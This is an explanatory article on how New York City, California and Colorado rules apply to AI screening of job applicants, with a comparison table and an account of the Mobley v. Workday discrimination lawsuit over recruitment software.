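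The employer is also the first to judge whether the law applies, and one that decides it doesn't will publish nothing, which makes violations hard to find. New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors found 17 potential violations among the 32 companies they reviewed, whereas the city department had found one. The comptroller's statement, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the department had particular trouble when employers had neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit.

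### California's two definitions

California has two sets of rules with very different thresholds for when they apply. One set, the civil rights regulations in force since October 2025, applies to a computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making" about employment. These regulations cover the filter and probably also its effect on the manager's choice, since the shortlist made her task easier. They mainly clarify that the state's ban on discrimination covers such tools and require employers to keep records. They do not give applicants a right to human review.

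The state's privacy regulations are narrower. They apply to technology that a business uses to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking", and they define substantial replacement as making a decision without human involvement. An earlier draft also included technology that substantially facilitates a human decision, but the regulator dropped that provision. Businesses that use covered technology for important decisions, including hiring, have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

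The definition of human involvement, however, requires that the person know how to interpret the output, review it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who rejects 990 people with one click has the authority but has reviewed nothing. The manager who reads ten applications satisfies the definition only for those ten people.

### Colorado's "materially influence"

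Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The old law would have required impact assessments and reasonable care to prevent discrimination, while the new one relies mainly on disclosure (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

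Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies when a program's output "materially influences" an important decision about a person, such as one on a job, a loan or public benefits. To materially influence a decision, the output must be more than a trivial factor in it and must affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise meaningfully altering how somebody makes the decision.

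The examples that follow "affects the outcome" in the law suggest that a program meets this test if it constrains the manager's choice, which a shortlist does even if her favourite is on it. Applicants would then not have to prove whom she would have hired from the full pool, as they would if the phrase required proof that the program changed the result. The law therefore clearly covers the 990 applicants left off the shortlist, and it may also cover the nine people she rejected after reading their applications. The state's attorney general may issue rules with examples and presumptions to clarify the phrase.

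Within 30 days of a rejection, the employer must explain the program's role in plain language and tell the applicant how to find out more. Applicants can correct false data and ask for a human review. The reviewer must consider the primary evidence, such as the application, and must not default to the program's output. But the employer has to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and an employer with 990 rejected applicants may well argue that reading all their applications is not commercially reasonable. Applicants cannot sue under the new law. Only the attorney general can enforce it, usually after giving a company 60 days to fix the problem if it can be fixed.

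The law's exclusions would apply to several of the systems described earlier. Its definition of an important decision leaves out online search, fraud prevention technologies and activities in which a program only organises information without producing a score or ranking that influences the decision. The law would therefore not cover a hotel ranking, and it probably would not cover a model that looks for fraud in benefit claims. Most of its provisions also do not apply to medical devices under federal supervision, which would include software for reading mammograms.

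The table shows how each rule applies to the same vacancy, assuming that each law covers the employer and that the manager reads all ten applications without seeing the scores.

| Rule | Applies to cutting the 990? | Applies to choosing among the ten? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably, with exceptions | No | In force |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Yes | Yes, since it covers the whole system | Postponement agreed in May 2026 |
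| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yes | No | In force, poorly enforced |
| California civil rights rules | Yes | Probably | In force |
| California privacy rules | Yes | No | Compliance due 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Yes | Probably | Due to start 1 January 2027 |

### Mobley v. Workday

Employers often use screening software written by another company. American federal law forbids employers to discriminate, and it defines "employer" to include an employer's agents. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) discusses the main lawsuit about whether a software vendor can be such an agent. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which makes recruitment software, in 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to companies that used its software. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. He alleges that Workday's tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

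In its 2024 order in *Mobley v. Workday*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted advertising on Workday's website that said the software could save time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". ("Dispositioning" is recruiters' jargon for recording an outcome, such as a rejection.) Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to proceed with the claim that Workday acted as its clients' agent. Her reason, quoted by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, was that the software, as Mobley described it, was "participating in the decision-making process" rather than applying employers' criteria "in a rote way".

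This test depends on how a program narrows the pool, not on how many people it removes. A program that rejects 990 of 1,000 applicants because they lack a required licence applies the employer's rule. One that rejects 990 because it predicts they will be less suitable makes a judgement that a recruiter would otherwise have made. Both narrow the pool by a factor of 100, or 6.64 bits, but only the second fits the judge's description of participation. At that stage she had to assume Mobley's allegations were true, so the order did not establish what Workday's software does.

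In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed people aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group. The claim has since survived Workday's argument, described by HR Dive, that the federal age law does not protect job applicants from practices that are neutral in form but disadvantage older people. Bussing concludes in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that a further order of 6 March 2026 changed little, although lawyers read a lot into it. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that on 22 June Lin refused to dismiss most of the plaintiffs' latest additions. These include a claim that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs such as gaps in employment. She also held that California's discrimination law can apply to applicants elsewhere, because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters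 in the state.

The current dispute is about whether applicants can sue together. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and on 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up that group and not to allow wider ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Members of the age group must show that Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. Workday says there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority. It also says that it is a vendor and made none of the challenged decisions, because recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject.

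That description may be right for applicants whose files a recruiter opened. But if the recruiter looked only at applications the software had rated highly, the lower-rated applicants were in the same position as the 990, and it would be misleading to say the recruiter had rejected them on the merits. Applicants cannot tell which happened, because a rejection email looks the same in either case and the evidence is in the records of Workday and its clients.

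Workday also compares the employers named in the plaintiffs' statements. Of these, 112 had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 had not, and applicants to both kinds of employer reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence. This is useful evidence that many people in the group may never have encountered the AI features, but it is weak evidence of what the features do. If 1,000 people apply for each job and one is hired, 999 will report rejection or silence whether or not an algorithm filtered them.

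A better comparison would measure whether the share of older applicants who reached an interview fell at the same employer after it switched a feature on. That would require applicants' ages, which Workday says are not in the data the plaintiffs obtained. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age and gave no opinion on causation. Judge Lin will hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027. The hearing concerns whether thousands of applicants have enough in common to sue as a group. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against any of them.
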